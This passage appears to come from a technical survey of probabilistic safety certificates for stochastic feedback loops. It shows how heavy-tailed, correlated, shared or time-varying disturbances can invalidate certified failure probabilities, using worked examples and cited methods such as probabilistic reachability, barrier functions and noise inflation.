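Sub-Gaussian noise may be unbounded, but its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. A random vector w with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² if

E[exp(λ⟨ℓ, w⟩)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

for every real number λ and every direction ℓ, meaning every vector of length 1. Here ⟨ℓ, w⟩ is the component of w in the direction ℓ. The left-hand side is the moment generating function of that component. For a Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, the two sides are equal. Uniform noise centred on zero qualifies, as does any bounded noise with mean zero.

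The variance proxy is never smaller than the variance and can be much larger. The previous section's disturbance with rare jumps of 3 is bounded, and therefore sub-Gaussian, with a variance of 0.012. Its smallest valid variance proxy is about 0.62, roughly fifty times the variance. An engineer who measures the variance of such noise and uses it as the proxy gets a false certificate, even though the noise is sub-Gaussian.

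In *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) use this assumption to compute probabilistic reachable sets, each of which contains the state at a given time with probability at least 1 − δ. If the reachable set does not intersect the unsafe set, the loop is safe at that time with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method compares the loop X′ = f(X) + w with a noise-free copy x′ = f(x) that starts in the same state, where f now includes the controller. Standard worst-case tools enclose all the states that the copy can reach. The method then needs a radius r that bounds the length of the deviation v = X − x with probability at least 1 − δ. Widening the enclosure by r in every direction gives a probabilistic reachable set.

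The simplest way is to follow the average of |v|². Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, so that one noise-free step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. If the disturbances are independent with mean zero and variance at most σ² in each of n dimensions, then after t steps the average of |v|² is at most nΨ, where

Ψ = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).

Markov's inequality then gives the radius √(nΨ/δ). It needs only a finite variance, but for δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 1,000 times √(nΨ).

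An exponential function would give a smaller radius, and the moment generating function of v is the obvious candidate. In a nonlinear loop, however, the mean of X generally differs from x, so v can have a large average in some direction, which spoils the bound for that direction. Liu and colleagues therefore average over all directions. For a fixed λ they define

Φ(v) = the average of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩) over all directions ℓ.

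The expectation of Φ(v) is the averaged moment generating function. Φ depends only on the length of v, never decreases as v gets longer, and equals 1 at v = 0.

The proof has three steps and is easiest to follow when L = 1. First, the deviation after one time step is v′ = f(X) − f(x) + w. The vector f(X) − f(x) is no longer than v, so Φ(f(X) − f(x)) ≤ Φ(v).

Second, adding w multiplies the expectation by a limited factor:

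E[Φ(v + w)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) · Φ(v).

This holds because exp(λ⟨ℓ, v + w⟩) is the product of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩) and exp(λ⟨ℓ, w⟩), and the sub-Gaussian condition bounds the expectation of the second factor in every direction. After t steps, the expectation of Φ(v) is at most exp(λ²σ²t/2).

Third, Φ grows exponentially, so Markov's inequality turns this bound on its mean into a bound on |v|. Choosing the best λ gives the radius

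r = √(Ψ(ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/δ))).

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) improves the constants to ε₁ = ln(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε², for any ε between 0 and 1. Rescaling the state extends the proof to other values of L. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the factor drops from √(1/δ) = 1,000 to √ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.7.

The second step fails when the noise has heavy tails. Under Student-t noise, exp(λ⟨ℓ, w⟩) has an infinite mean for every nonzero λ, whatever the degrees of freedom. The Lipschitz argument and the comparison with the noise-free copy still work, so the radius √(nΨ/δ) still applies to the loop as long as the variance is finite.

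In the example loop, √Ψ is at most 0.167. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the exponential method gives a radius of 0.90 and the variance method gives 167. Under the Student-t law with 3 degrees of freedom, the state exceeds a radius of about 9.5 with probability 10⁻⁶, so the exponential radius is too small by a factor of about ten and the variance radius is too large by a factor of almost eighteen.

These radii apply to one time step. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(T/δ) makes them cover all T steps of a run and enlarges them only slightly. Another approach is to bound all the disturbances with high probability, then assume the worst disturbance within that bound at every step. Liu and colleagues show that this gives a much looser result. When L = 1, the radius grows in proportion to t instead of √t.

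They also tested their method on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft following a straight path. All 2,000 flights of 200 steps stayed inside the sets computed for δ = 10⁻⁴. They drew the disturbances from a Gaussian, so the results are evidence about the calculation but not about the tails of real disturbances. They modelled the wind separately, as a bounded input with no probability distribution.

### Jumps in continuous time

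In continuous time, the usual noise is Brownian motion, whose change over any interval is Gaussian. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) introduced the averaged moment generating function method for this setting and assumed a bounded diffusion coefficient. These assumptions give the model light tails. If the coefficient can grow with the state, the state can become heavy-tailed even though the driving noise is Gaussian.

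*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, under Brownian noise and regularity conditions, a polynomial barrier function exists whenever the loop meets the required safety probability with a strict margin. It leaves more general kinds of noise to future work.

A Poisson process can add sudden jumps that occur at random times and at a known average rate. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2022) combines Brownian and Poisson noise and bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe region in finite time. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) also covers controllers for jump-diffusion systems whose state is only partly observed.

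In a model with random jumps, the expected rate of change of a barrier B has an extra term, the jump rate multiplied by the average change in B at a jump. The barrier method works if that average is finite. Jumps of a fixed size satisfy this for any continuous B, but jumps with infinite variance rule out a quadratic B. α-stable Lévy noise with α < 2, a standard model of motion with very large jumps, also rules out a quadratic B because its variance is infinite.

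### Bounded noise and bounded state spaces

Neural certificates seem to avoid these conditions only because they move the tail assumption into the definition of the state space. A continuous V on a closed and bounded state space has a finite expectation under every noise law. Žikelić and colleagues define the dynamics as a function that maps every state, control and disturbance back into the same bounded set, so in their model the loop cannot leave that set, however large the disturbance.

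Their experiments are consistent with this assumption because the noise is small and bounded. In all three tasks, the noise follows a triangular distribution on the interval from −1 to 1, scaled by a small factor, so it never falls more than 2.45 standard deviations from the mean. In the two-dimensional linear system, the noise moves the first coordinate by at most 0.01 per step, and the unsafe strips at the edges of the state space are 0.1 wide, so a single disturbance cannot carry the state across a strip. The certified probabilities of 90% to 93% therefore do not show how the method performs under unbounded noise.

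For unbounded noise, the method first transforms each component to a bounded range, which it can divide into finitely many cells. The outermost cells still represent arbitrarily large disturbances, and V has a finite upper bound there only because the next state is assumed to stay in the bounded set.

If noise can push the loop out of the state space, the proof must specify what happens next. Cao and colleagues cautiously treat everything outside as unsafe. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) follows another common convention and freezes the process in its last state before it leaves. If that state is safe, the run counts as safe forever.

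One of their examples shows how much this can matter. The loop is x′ = 0.5x + 0.05w with standard Gaussian w, the state space runs from 0 to 3, the initial state is between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe set runs from 1.6 to 1.9. A polynomial barrier of degree 10 certifies a probability of 0.389 that the process never enters the unsafe set. The state roughly halves at each step and soon comes close to 0, where about half of all disturbances push it below 0 and out of the state space. The model stops the process there, but a real loop would keep running. With Student-t noise of the same standard deviation and 3 degrees of freedom, a disturbance would push the real loop's state into the unsafe set once every few hundred thousand steps on average.

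The freezing rule also counts a run as safe if a disturbance carries the state past the unsafe set and out of the state space. Suppose the state space of the example loop runs from −1 to 1, and the states at least 0.75 from the centre are unsafe. If the loop starts at 0, a disturbance larger than 1 takes it out of the state space. Such disturbances make up 43% of those larger than 0.75 under the Student-t law, but less than one in a billion under the Gaussian law.

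### Student-t noise in the example loop

With its limit at 0.75, the example loop has a certified failure probability of 0.068%. If the true noise is instead Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 0.1, a disturbance of size 0.75 or more has probability 0.00099 at each step. Because the noise is symmetric, at least half of these disturbances push the state away from 0, and each of those takes the loop past the limit. The failure probability is therefore at least 0.00049 per step, whatever the current state, and at least 4.8% over 100 steps.

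The Student-t density is symmetric and peaks at 0, so the next state is more likely to land between −0.75 and 0.75 from a present state of 0 than from any other. The next step therefore fails with probability at least 0.00099 from every state, and the failure probability over 100 steps is at least 9.4%. This is more than 130 times the certified value, even though the noise has exactly the assumed mean and standard deviation.

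With the limit at 3, the quadratic certificate's bound of 11.1% still holds because the mean and variance have not changed. The next table compares what can be proved for the example loop under different assumptions. The variance-only row uses the sharper barrier formula of Santoyo and colleagues.

| Noise at each step | Failure probability, limit 0.75 | Failure probability, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|
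| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | at most 0.068% | below 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Any sub-Gaussian law with variance proxy 0.01 | at most 0.80% | below 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| Any law with mean 0 and variance 0.01 | at most 83% | at most 10.5% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 0.1 | at least 9.4% | at least 0.16% |

Replacing the Gaussian assumption with a sub-Gaussian one raises the bound for the limit at 0.75 about twelvefold, but the bound then also holds for uniform and many other distributions. Dropping the light-tail assumption raises the bound to 83%, which is useless in practice. An engineer who cannot justify light tails has to move the limit further out, improve the controller or learn more about the tail.

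Bounding even one tail probability can tighten the guarantee. Suppose a disturbance exceeds 1.2 with probability at most 0.00024, as under this Student-t law, and the noise is symmetric with variance 0.01. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one such disturbance is at most 2.4%. If none occurs, replacing disturbances above 1.2 with 0 leaves the run unchanged. The modified noise is bounded, so Freedman's inequality applies and bounds the probability of reaching the limit of 3 at 1.1%. Together, the two bounds give a failure bound of about 3.6%, a third of the quadratic certificate's. The tail probability is difficult to establish from data because disturbances this large occur about once in 4,000 steps.

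With 2 or fewer degrees of freedom, the Student-t distribution has infinite variance. The expected next value of x²/9 is then infinite in every state, so no constant c satisfies the barrier condition and the certificate provides no guarantee.

Capping the barrier at 1 restores a finite expectation. The function min(x²/9, 1) is nonnegative and equals 1 beyond the limit, so it meets the other conditions for a barrier. With 2 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation is infinite and can't be matched, so this example keeps the scale factor of the Student-t law above. The expected value of the capped barrier rises by at most 0.0028 per step, which bounds the failure probability over 100 steps at 28%. The true probability is at least 3.6%.

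Other methods with bounded certificates also need no moments. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes Gaussian noise only to simplify the presentation. The method only requires computing, or bounding from above, the probability of moving from a state into a given region. However, knowing the variance is no longer enough for such a proof. The 28% figure depends on the assumed probabilities of large disturbances, and it can be wrong if the real tail is heavier.

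## Independence between time steps

A gust of wind lasts for seconds, while a flight controller may act a hundred times a second. One gust therefore pushes the aircraft in the same direction for many time steps, so the disturbances at those steps are correlated. Safety certificates usually don't account for this correlation. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) assumes that disturbances are i.i.d. in time, as does *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which presents a monitor for detecting learned certificates that fail in operation.

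Correlation between time steps does not change the distribution of the disturbance at each step. An engineer can know that distribution exactly, including its tails, and still certify a failure probability hundreds of times too small by assuming the steps are independent.

### How a lasting gust breaks the proof

The simplest model of a lasting gust is first-order autoregressive noise,

wₖ = r·wₖ₋₁ + eₖ,

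where r is the correlation between consecutive disturbances and the eₖ are independent. In the example loop, eₖ is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1√(1 − r²), which keeps the standard deviation of w at 0.1. If steps are Δ seconds apart and the correlation fades over a time τ, then r = exp(−Δ/τ). At ten steps a second, r = 0.95 describes gusts with a correlation time of about two seconds. Engineers call noise with such a memory coloured, and noise without it white.

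The proof of the reach-avoid theorem fails at the equality in line (1), because the verifier's average ignores the loop's history. For the example loop and the function x², the verifier computes

E[x'²] = 0.64x² + 0.01.

The history contains the previous disturbance, because w_previous is the present state minus 0.8 times the one before it. The correct expectation is

E[x'² | past] = (0.8x + r·w_previous)² + 0.01(1 − r²).

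The bracket is large when x and w_previous have the same sign, so the certificate can rise in expectation when a gust is already pushing the system outward. Suppose r = 0.95, x = 0.45 and the last disturbance was 0.2. The verifier calculates that x² will fall on average from 0.203 to 0.140, but it rises on average to 0.303. The barrier x²/9 therefore rises by an average of 0.0112 in one step, about ten times the proof's limit of 0.0011.

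This combination of a large x and an outward gust is common, because the gust usually caused the large x. Once the run has settled, the average disturbance given only the present state is 0.194x. The expected next state is therefore 0.994x, not 0.8x, so the disturbance almost cancels the controller's pull towards the centre. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* (2026) addresses the same effect when steering the mean and covariance of a system under autoregressive noise. The state depends on past noise, which predicts future noise, so the calculation has to include the covariance between the state and the noise.

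### The effect on the example loop

The state's long-run variance follows from two equations. Write a = 0.8, let σ² = 0.01 be the variance of w, and let C be the average of xₖwₖ. Squaring x' = ax + w and averaging gives

Var(x) = a²Var(x) + 2aC + σ².

Under independence C is zero. With autoregressive noise, multiplying the equations for the next state and the next disturbance gives C = r(aC + σ²), so C = rσ²/(1 − ar). Substituting this into the first equation yields

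Var(x) = σ²/(1 − a²) × (1 + ar)/(1 − ar).

The first factor is the variance under independent noise, and the second is how much correlation multiplies it. For r = 0.95, the second factor is 1.76/0.24 = 7.33, which raises the state's standard deviation from 0.167 to 0.451.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | State's standard deviation | Probability of being beyond 0.75 at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
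| 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.00068% |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 0.181 | 0.0033% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.255 | 0.32% |
| 0.9 | 6.14 | 0.413 | 6.9% |
| 0.95 | 7.33 | 0.451 | 9.7% |
| 1 (constant for the whole run) | 9 | 0.5 | 13.4% |

The certificate for the limit of 0.75 bounds the failure probability over all 100 steps at 0.068%. With r = 0.95, the state is beyond the limit at the last step with probability 9.7%, and the probability of failing at some point in the run is at least 30%, more than 400 times the certified value. This lower bound is the sum of the probabilities of being outside the limit at steps 25, 50, 75 and 100, minus the probabilities of being outside at each pair of those steps. Even a correlation of 0.1, which is easy to miss in a short record, multiplies the per-step tail probability by almost five.

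Correlation can also make a loop safer, because the factor (1 + ar)/(1 − ar) is below 1 when a and r have opposite signs. If successive disturbances tend to cancel (r = −0.5), the state's standard deviation in the example loop falls to 0.109. In a loop that overcorrects, with a = −0.8, positively correlated disturbances reduce the variance and negatively correlated ones increase it.

The proof of the loose certificate, with its limit at 3, is invalid, but its conclusion is still true for Gaussian gusts. The limit is now 6.6 standard deviations from the centre instead of 18, and the tail probabilities over 100 steps add up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, far below the certified 11.1%.

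Other correlated noise with the same mean and variance can invalidate the guarantee. For example, the disturbance could be zero at most steps, with a burst of five equal disturbances of size 0.9, in a random direction, beginning about once in 400 steps. The per-step variance is still 0.01. One burst carries the state from 0 to 0.9 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096) = 3.03, so the loop fails with probability of about 21% over 100 steps. A single jump would need to be of size 3 to cause the same failure, and at the same variance such jumps could occur less than half as often as the bursts.

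### Adding the gust to the state

The exact repair is to make the gust part of the state. Let g be the last disturbance. The pair (x, g) then follows

x' = 0.8x + 0.95g + e,  g' = 0.95g + e,

where e is independent from step to step and has a standard deviation of 0.031. The augmented state (x, g) has the Markov property, so the equality in line (1) holds again and the theorems apply unchanged.

For the limit of 3, one valid barrier is

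B(x, g) = 0.14x² − 0.5xg + 2.4g².

It is never smaller than x²/9, so it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Its value never rises without the fresh noise e, which adds 0.000975 × (0.14 − 0.5 + 2.4) = 0.00199 per step on average. Over 100 steps, this adds 0.199 to the bound on the failure probability.

The starting value contributes the rest. The loop starts at x = 0, but the proof now also requires a distribution for the initial gust, which the original certificate did not. If g starts with its usual standard deviation of 0.1, the average starting value of B is 0.024 and the failure bound is 22%. If the run starts in a strong gust of 0.3, the starting value is 0.216 and the bound is 42%. A drone that takes off only in calm air and one that launches from a moving ship need different initial distributions, even if the wind is the same once they are flying.

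Adding g to the state also increases the number of dimensions, so a grid of 300 cells for x becomes one of 90,000 cells if g also needs 300. For a drone with gusts along three axes, even a coarse grid of ten cells per gust axis multiplies the total number of cells by 1,000. Dryden filters, the turbulence models common in aircraft design, are also linear filters driven by white noise, and some of them need two extra variables per axis. If the noise's correlations fade only as a power of time, no finite number of such variables reproduces it exactly.

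The controller usually cannot measure the gust, g. This does not invalidate the certificate, because g appears only in the proof and the network computes its output from x. But that output has to be acceptable for every gust that might accompany a given x. In the example loop, a controller that received g as an input could output −0.2x − 0.95g and cancel the predictable part of the next disturbance. The state's standard deviation would fall from 0.451 to 0.052, and the limit of 0.75 would be 14 standard deviations away. In the example loop, two successive states determine g exactly. A real machine with noisy sensors and an imperfect model can only estimate g, and the proof must then account for the estimation error.

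### Replacing the gusts with stronger white noise

A simpler fix keeps the original state and replaces the coloured noise with white noise of larger variance. A common choice is to match the long-run variance, which is the variance of the sum of many disturbances, divided by the number of disturbances. For autoregressive noise it is σ²(1 + r)/(1 − r), or 39σ² when r = 0.95. White noise with this variance gives the example loop a standard deviation of 1.04, compared with the true value of 0.451.

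The long-run variance gives an overestimate because it describes how gusts add up over hundreds of steps, while most of a disturbance's effect on the loop dies out after five or ten. The approximation is good when disturbances affect the loop for much longer than gusts stay correlated. As a approaches 1, the exact factor (1 + ar)/(1 − ar) approaches the long-run factor (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Matching the long-run variance is not always conservative either. In the overcorrecting loop x' = −0.8x + w with alternating disturbances (r = −0.5), correlation multiplies the state's variance by 2.33, but the long-run factor is 1/3. The engineer would therefore lower the modelled noise variance and underestimate the state's variance sevenfold. For a linear loop, the safe level is the peak of the noise's frequency spectrum, which for alternating disturbances is not at frequency zero.

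Fiacchini and Alamo (2020), in *Probabilistic reachable and invariant sets for linear systems with correlated disturbance*, call independence in time often unrealistic and derive a smaller inflation. For a linear loop x' = Ax + w, they define a correlation bound as any matrix Γ with

A·E[xwᵀ] + E[wxᵀ]·Aᵀ + E[wwᵀ] ≤ Γ

at every step, starting from x = 0. The first two terms are the covariance between state and noise that independence sets to zero. White noise with covariance Γ then produces a state covariance at least as large as the true one. In the example loop the left-hand side is 2aC + σ², so the smallest valid inflation is 7.33 and the resulting standard deviation is exactly 0.451.

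Fiacchini and Alamo give a formula for Γ that uses only an upper bound on the noise covariance and a bound on how fast the correlations fade. The engineer does not need to know the correlations exactly, and the noise need not be stationary. For the example loop with r = 0.95, the formula gives 7.33, the same factor as the exact correlations give. If the correlations are not assumed to fade, it gives a factor of 9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as for a disturbance that stays constant throughout the run. An engineer who knows the variance of w but nothing about its correlations can therefore use a factor of 9 instead of the 39 obtained by matching the long-run variance.

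A loop that corrects errors quickly needs less inflation. Without noise, the loop in Fiacchini and Alamo's simulations removes at least 70% of a deviation per step along each of its natural directions. An inflation factor of about 2.5 is enough for both a slowly fading disturbance and a constant one. They ran 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps for each of five permitted violation probabilities between 10% and 50%. The observed frequency of violations stayed below the permitted value at every step.

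The method is for linear loops, but part of it also applies to neural controllers. If one noise-free step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L < 1, the root-mean-square deviation from the noise-free trajectory never exceeds σ√n/(1 − L) in n dimensions, however the noise is correlated across time steps. For the example loop, this bound is again 0.5. For L = 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps t, rather than √t as it would under independence, so after 100 steps it is ten times as large.

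Even with inflation, the sets of Fiacchini and Alamo contain the state with the stated probability only at each step considered separately. They do not bound the probability that the state stays inside throughout the run.

### Adding up the true per-step probabilities

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The baseline certificate for the limit of 0.75 is such a sum. Its proof used independence only to calculate the state's variance, so correcting the variance repairs the proof.

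With r = 0.95, the corrected sum for the limit of 0.75 is more than 9, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The sum is this large partly because the loop does fail at least 30% of the time, and partly because an excursion beyond 0.75 now lasts about eleven steps on average and the sum counts every one of them. Counting entries into the unsafe region instead of steps spent there lowers the bound to about 0.8, but this requires the joint distribution of two consecutive states. To keep the certified 0.068% with the plain sum, the engineer would have to move the limit out to 4.5 standard deviations, which is now 2.03.

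For the limit of 3, the sum works well if the variance is accurate:

| Noise used in the calculation | Variance factor | State's standard deviation | Summed tail probabilities, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, as first assumed | 1 | 0.167 | below 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Autoregressive, r = 0.95, or white noise matched to it | 7.33 | 0.451 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gaussian with any correlations | 9 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
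| White noise with the same long-run variance | 39 | 1.04 | 39% |

These figures rely on Gaussian tails. A bound that uses only the variance would be 2.3% per step with r = 0.95, which adds up to more than 100% over the run.

The third row can also be derived without calculating the state's variance. If no disturbance exceeds 0.6, the state cannot reach 0.6/(1 − 0.8) = 3. A Gaussian disturbance exceeds 0.6 with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the probability that any of 100 does is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. This argument suits neural feedback loops because worst-case verifiers can handle the bounded disturbances that remain. It is overly conservative for independent noise, which is very unlikely to produce large disturbances in the same direction at every step, but lasting gusts produce nearly that pattern.

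In a nonlinear loop, the true distribution of the state at each step rarely has a closed form, so it has to come from a verified calculation on the augmented state or from data. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses recorded disturbance trajectories and requires only that the trajectories be independent of each other, so disturbances within a trajectory may be correlated.

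Liu and colleagues point out that the union bound can be very conservative over long horizons and does not apply in continuous time, where a run contains infinitely many instants. Supermartingale methods avoid both problems but require the correct conditional expectation at every step.

### Brownian motion as a limit

Continuous-time certificates, such as those of Neustroev and colleagues, use Brownian motion, whose increments over non-overlapping intervals are independent, however short the intervals. No physical disturbance has this property; Brownian motion is the limit as a disturbance's correlation time τ goes to zero with its long-run variance held fixed.

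The limit is accurate when τ is short compared with the loop's time scales. Suppose the loop's state decays at rate κ, so that dx/dt = −κx + w, where w is an exponentially correlated disturbance. The state's variance under the matching Brownian motion is then 1 + κτ times the true variance. If gusts last a tenth as long as the loop's response, the error is 10%. In the example loop, the gusts last about 19.5 steps and the response about 4.5, so the factor is 5.4, close to the ratio of 39 to 7.33 above. The Brownian model is therefore cautious here, but it gives a much weaker guarantee.

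A far more dangerous error is to take the variance of single samples and treat the samples as independent. Suppose a drone drifts with a wind that has a standard deviation of 1 m/s and a correlation time of 2 s. After 10 s with no correction, the standard deviation of its position is 5.7 m. Sampling the wind 100 times a second and assuming independence would give 0.32 m, and sampling 1,000 times a second would give 0.1 m. Shorter time steps make the model worse because it treats the wind in each step as unrelated to the wind in the step before, however little time separates them.

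Brownian motion also overestimates drift over times shorter than τ. In the first 0.1 s, the wind hardly changes and the drone drifts by about 0.1 m. The matching Brownian motion gives 0.63 m, because its spread grows as the square root of time. A certificate based on it could therefore fail to prove that a fast manoeuvre near an obstacle is safe, even when it is.

When the noise multiplies the state, the limit can change the answer from safe to unsafe. Neustroev and colleagues mention the equation dX = X dt + X dW, whose solution under the usual Itô calculus is X₀·exp(t/2 + W). By the Wong–Zakai theorem, smooth noise with a shrinking correlation time converges to a different solution, X₀·exp(t + W). The two solutions would agree if the noise were added to the state, but here their equations differ by a drift of X/2.

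This drift can invalidate a certificate. With 0.25X dt as the first term, the function |X|^0.2 falls on average by 3% per unit of time under the Itô reading, and the state tends to 0. For the limit of smooth gusts, the same function rises by 7% per unit of time, and the state grows without bound. An engineer who knows about the missing drift can easily correct the Itô calculation by adding the drift to the model before computing the certificate.

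### Random delays

Memory can also affect when a system moves, not just which way the noise pushes it. *Fractional Risk Analysis of Stochastic Systems with Jumps and Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that pause for random periods with a heavy-tailed distribution. The state at time t is X(Eₜ), where X is an ordinary Markov process and E is an independent random clock that stops during each pause. The system's future then depends on how long the current pause has lasted, so the state alone is not Markov.

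The safety probability up to time T is the average of Q(E_T), where Q(s) is the probability that the ordinary process stays safe up to time s. Sun and colleagues prove that this average solves a differential equation with a fractional time derivative, which depends on the whole past instead of only the present. They test the equation on a system with memory and steady drift that has to recover into a safe set. The results match simulation, and the probabilities differ substantially from those without memory.

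The direction of the error depends on the time horizon. With the parameter value 0.4 from that test, the clock advances 0.45 units on average after 0.1 units of real time, but only 2.8 after 10. A calculation without the random clock therefore tends to understate movement early on and overstate it later. Over unlimited time, the clock runs through every value, so the system visits the same states as the ordinary process. An infinite-horizon safety certificate for X remains valid because the pauses change only when a failure happens.

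Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to solve the equation for systems with both jumps and memory. Its relative error was about 1% on new systems from the training family and 2.4% on a system outside it. These are measured errors rather than proved bounds, so the network can estimate risk but can't certify it.

### Wind shared by two aircraft

Two machines in the same air also share disturbances. Air traffic control is a well-studied case. Two aircraft are in conflict when they come closer than a minimum distance, which is 5 nautical miles en route and 3 near airports. Earlier probabilistic methods generally treated the two aircraft's position errors as uncorrelated Gaussian variables. Hu and Prandini (2003), in *Aircraft Conflict Detection*, argue that this is unrealistic because wind causes most of the error, and nearby aircraft encounter nearly the same wind.

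Their model keeps independence in time and drops it in space. The random wind at each point is a Brownian motion, and the correlation between two points is h(d), which falls from 1 at distance d = 0 towards 0 far away. Subtracting one aircraft's motion from the other's gives the equation for their relative position Y,

dY = v dt + σ√(2(1 − h(|Y|))) dW,

where v is the planned relative velocity. Hu and Prandini derive the noise term by treating h as locally constant, since it changes much more slowly than the wind. The noise shrinks as the aircraft approach each other. Since it depends only on the present separation, Y is still a Markov process, and the probability of conflict can be computed by replacing it with a Markov chain on a grid.

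Hu and Prandini mapped the conflict probability for the correlation function h(d) = exp(−cd), with c = 1 and c = 0.01, and a protected zone of radius 3. At large distances, the relative noise is similar for both values of c. At the edge of the zone, it is 1.38σ for c = 1 and 0.24σ for c = 0.01. Changing c altered both the shape and extent of the contours of equal conflict probability, and they conclude that the correlation cannot generally be neglected.

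Glover and Lygeros (2004), in *A Stochastic Hybrid Model for Air Traffic Control Simulation*, model wind as correlated in time as well, using statistics from weather data. They simulated two aircraft for 20 minutes. The standard deviation of the separation between them was 305 m with correlated wind and 5,000 m with independent wind for each aircraft. The standard deviation of their average position was larger with correlated wind, at 7,120 m compared with 5,250 m, because the shared wind pushes both aircraft the same way.

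Ignoring the shared wind therefore overstates the risk for aircraft that should pass safely and understates it for aircraft on course for a conflict. As a rough illustration, if the separation along one line is Gaussian and the minimum is 5 nautical miles (9.26 km), a planned separation of 12 km gives a 29% probability of conflict under the independent model and practically zero under the correlated one. With a planned separation of 9 km, the probabilities are 52% and 80%, respectively. Glover and Lygeros expect the main practical effect to be unnecessary alerts.

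## Noise whose law changes over time

A safety proof can fail even when disturbances are independent from step to step, because a condition checked under one noise law may not hold under a later one. For example, wind is usually stronger at noon than at dawn, a weather front can make calm air gusty within minutes, and a worn bearing shakes a rotor a little more each month. How much an engineer can still prove depends on whether they know the schedule of these changes, only their probabilities, or nothing about them.

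### Changes on a known schedule

If the engineer knows the law at every step in advance, the certificate can be a different function at each step. Mazouz and colleagues construct such certificates for reaching a target within H steps. Their function R(x, i) estimates the probability of success from state x with i steps left. In simplified form, it has to meet these conditions:

1. R is never negative. It is at most 1 in the target set and 0 in the unsafe set.
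2. With no steps left, R is 0 everywhere outside the target.
3. In all other states, R(x, i) ≤ E[R(x', i − 1)] + βᵢ, where βᵢ ≥ 0 is an error allowance for that step.
4. R(x, H) ≥ γ in every initial state.

The loop then has the reach-avoid property with probability at least γ minus the sum of the βᵢ. The proof works backwards from the last step and shows that R(x, i), less the allowances used so far, never exceeds the true probability of success. The published conditions include further slack because a polynomial can't be exactly 0 across a region. The reach-avoid supermartingale V of Žikelić and colleagues gives the special case R = 1 − V/λ, which uses the same function at every step.

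The theorem assumes i.i.d. disturbances, but the backward argument does not require them to be identically distributed. Each step has its own inequality, so the expectation in the third condition can use the disturbance law for that step.

Using a sequence of polynomials instead of a single one makes the optimisation problem larger. For polynomials of the same degree, the worst-case amount of computation grows by a factor of (H + 1)³, but in practice a lower degree is often enough. For a three-dimensional aircraft model and 30 steps, a single polynomial of degree 24 certified a probability of 0.70 in about 7 minutes, and a sequence of polynomials of degree 6 certified 0.99 in about 19 minutes.

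Moving obstacles raise the same problem because the unsafe set changes with time. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, solve it either by adding the obstacles' positions to the state, which makes the unsafe set constant in the larger state space, or by using a separate barrier function with its own allowed increase cᵢ at each step. A clock can be added to the state in the same way, and for a daily cycle that repeats forever, the time of day is enough.

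Using separate allowances for calm and gusty steps gives the example loop a tighter bound. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in calm air and 0.3 in gusty air, and 20 of the 100 steps are gusty. With the limit at 3, the barrier x²/9 may rise by 0.00111 in a calm step and 0.01 in a gusty one, so the failure probability is at most 80 × 0.00111 + 20 × 0.01 = 28.9%. With a single allowance for all steps, c would have to be 0.01 and the bound would be 100%. The 28.9% bound holds for any schedule with at most 20 gusty steps, whenever they occur.

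Each step multiplies the state's variance by 0.64 and adds that step's noise variance, so the risk stays elevated after the gusts end. With the limit at 0.75, the probability that the state is outside it is 13.4% at the end of a long gusty spell, 6.9% after one calm step, and 0.1% after five.

### Random switching between regimes

Often the engineer knows that calm and gusty spells alternate but not when. The usual model gives the noise a mode, which changes from i to j with probability pᵢⱼ at each step. The mode joins the state, and the certificate becomes a set of functions, one for each mode. If wᵢ is a disturbance drawn from the law of mode i, the barrier condition is

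Σⱼ pᵢⱼ E[Bⱼ(f(x, π(x), wᵢ))] ≤ Bᵢ(x) + c

for every mode i and every safe state x. The left-hand side averages over both the next disturbance and the next mode. State and mode together have the Markov property, so the earlier proof applies without change.

In the example loop, let calm air turn gusty with probability 0.002 per step and gusty air turn calm with probability 0.02. Calm spells then last 500 steps on average and gusty spells 50. For the limit at 3, one valid certificate is

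B_calm = x²/9,  B_gusty = x²/9 + 0.404,  c = 0.00192.

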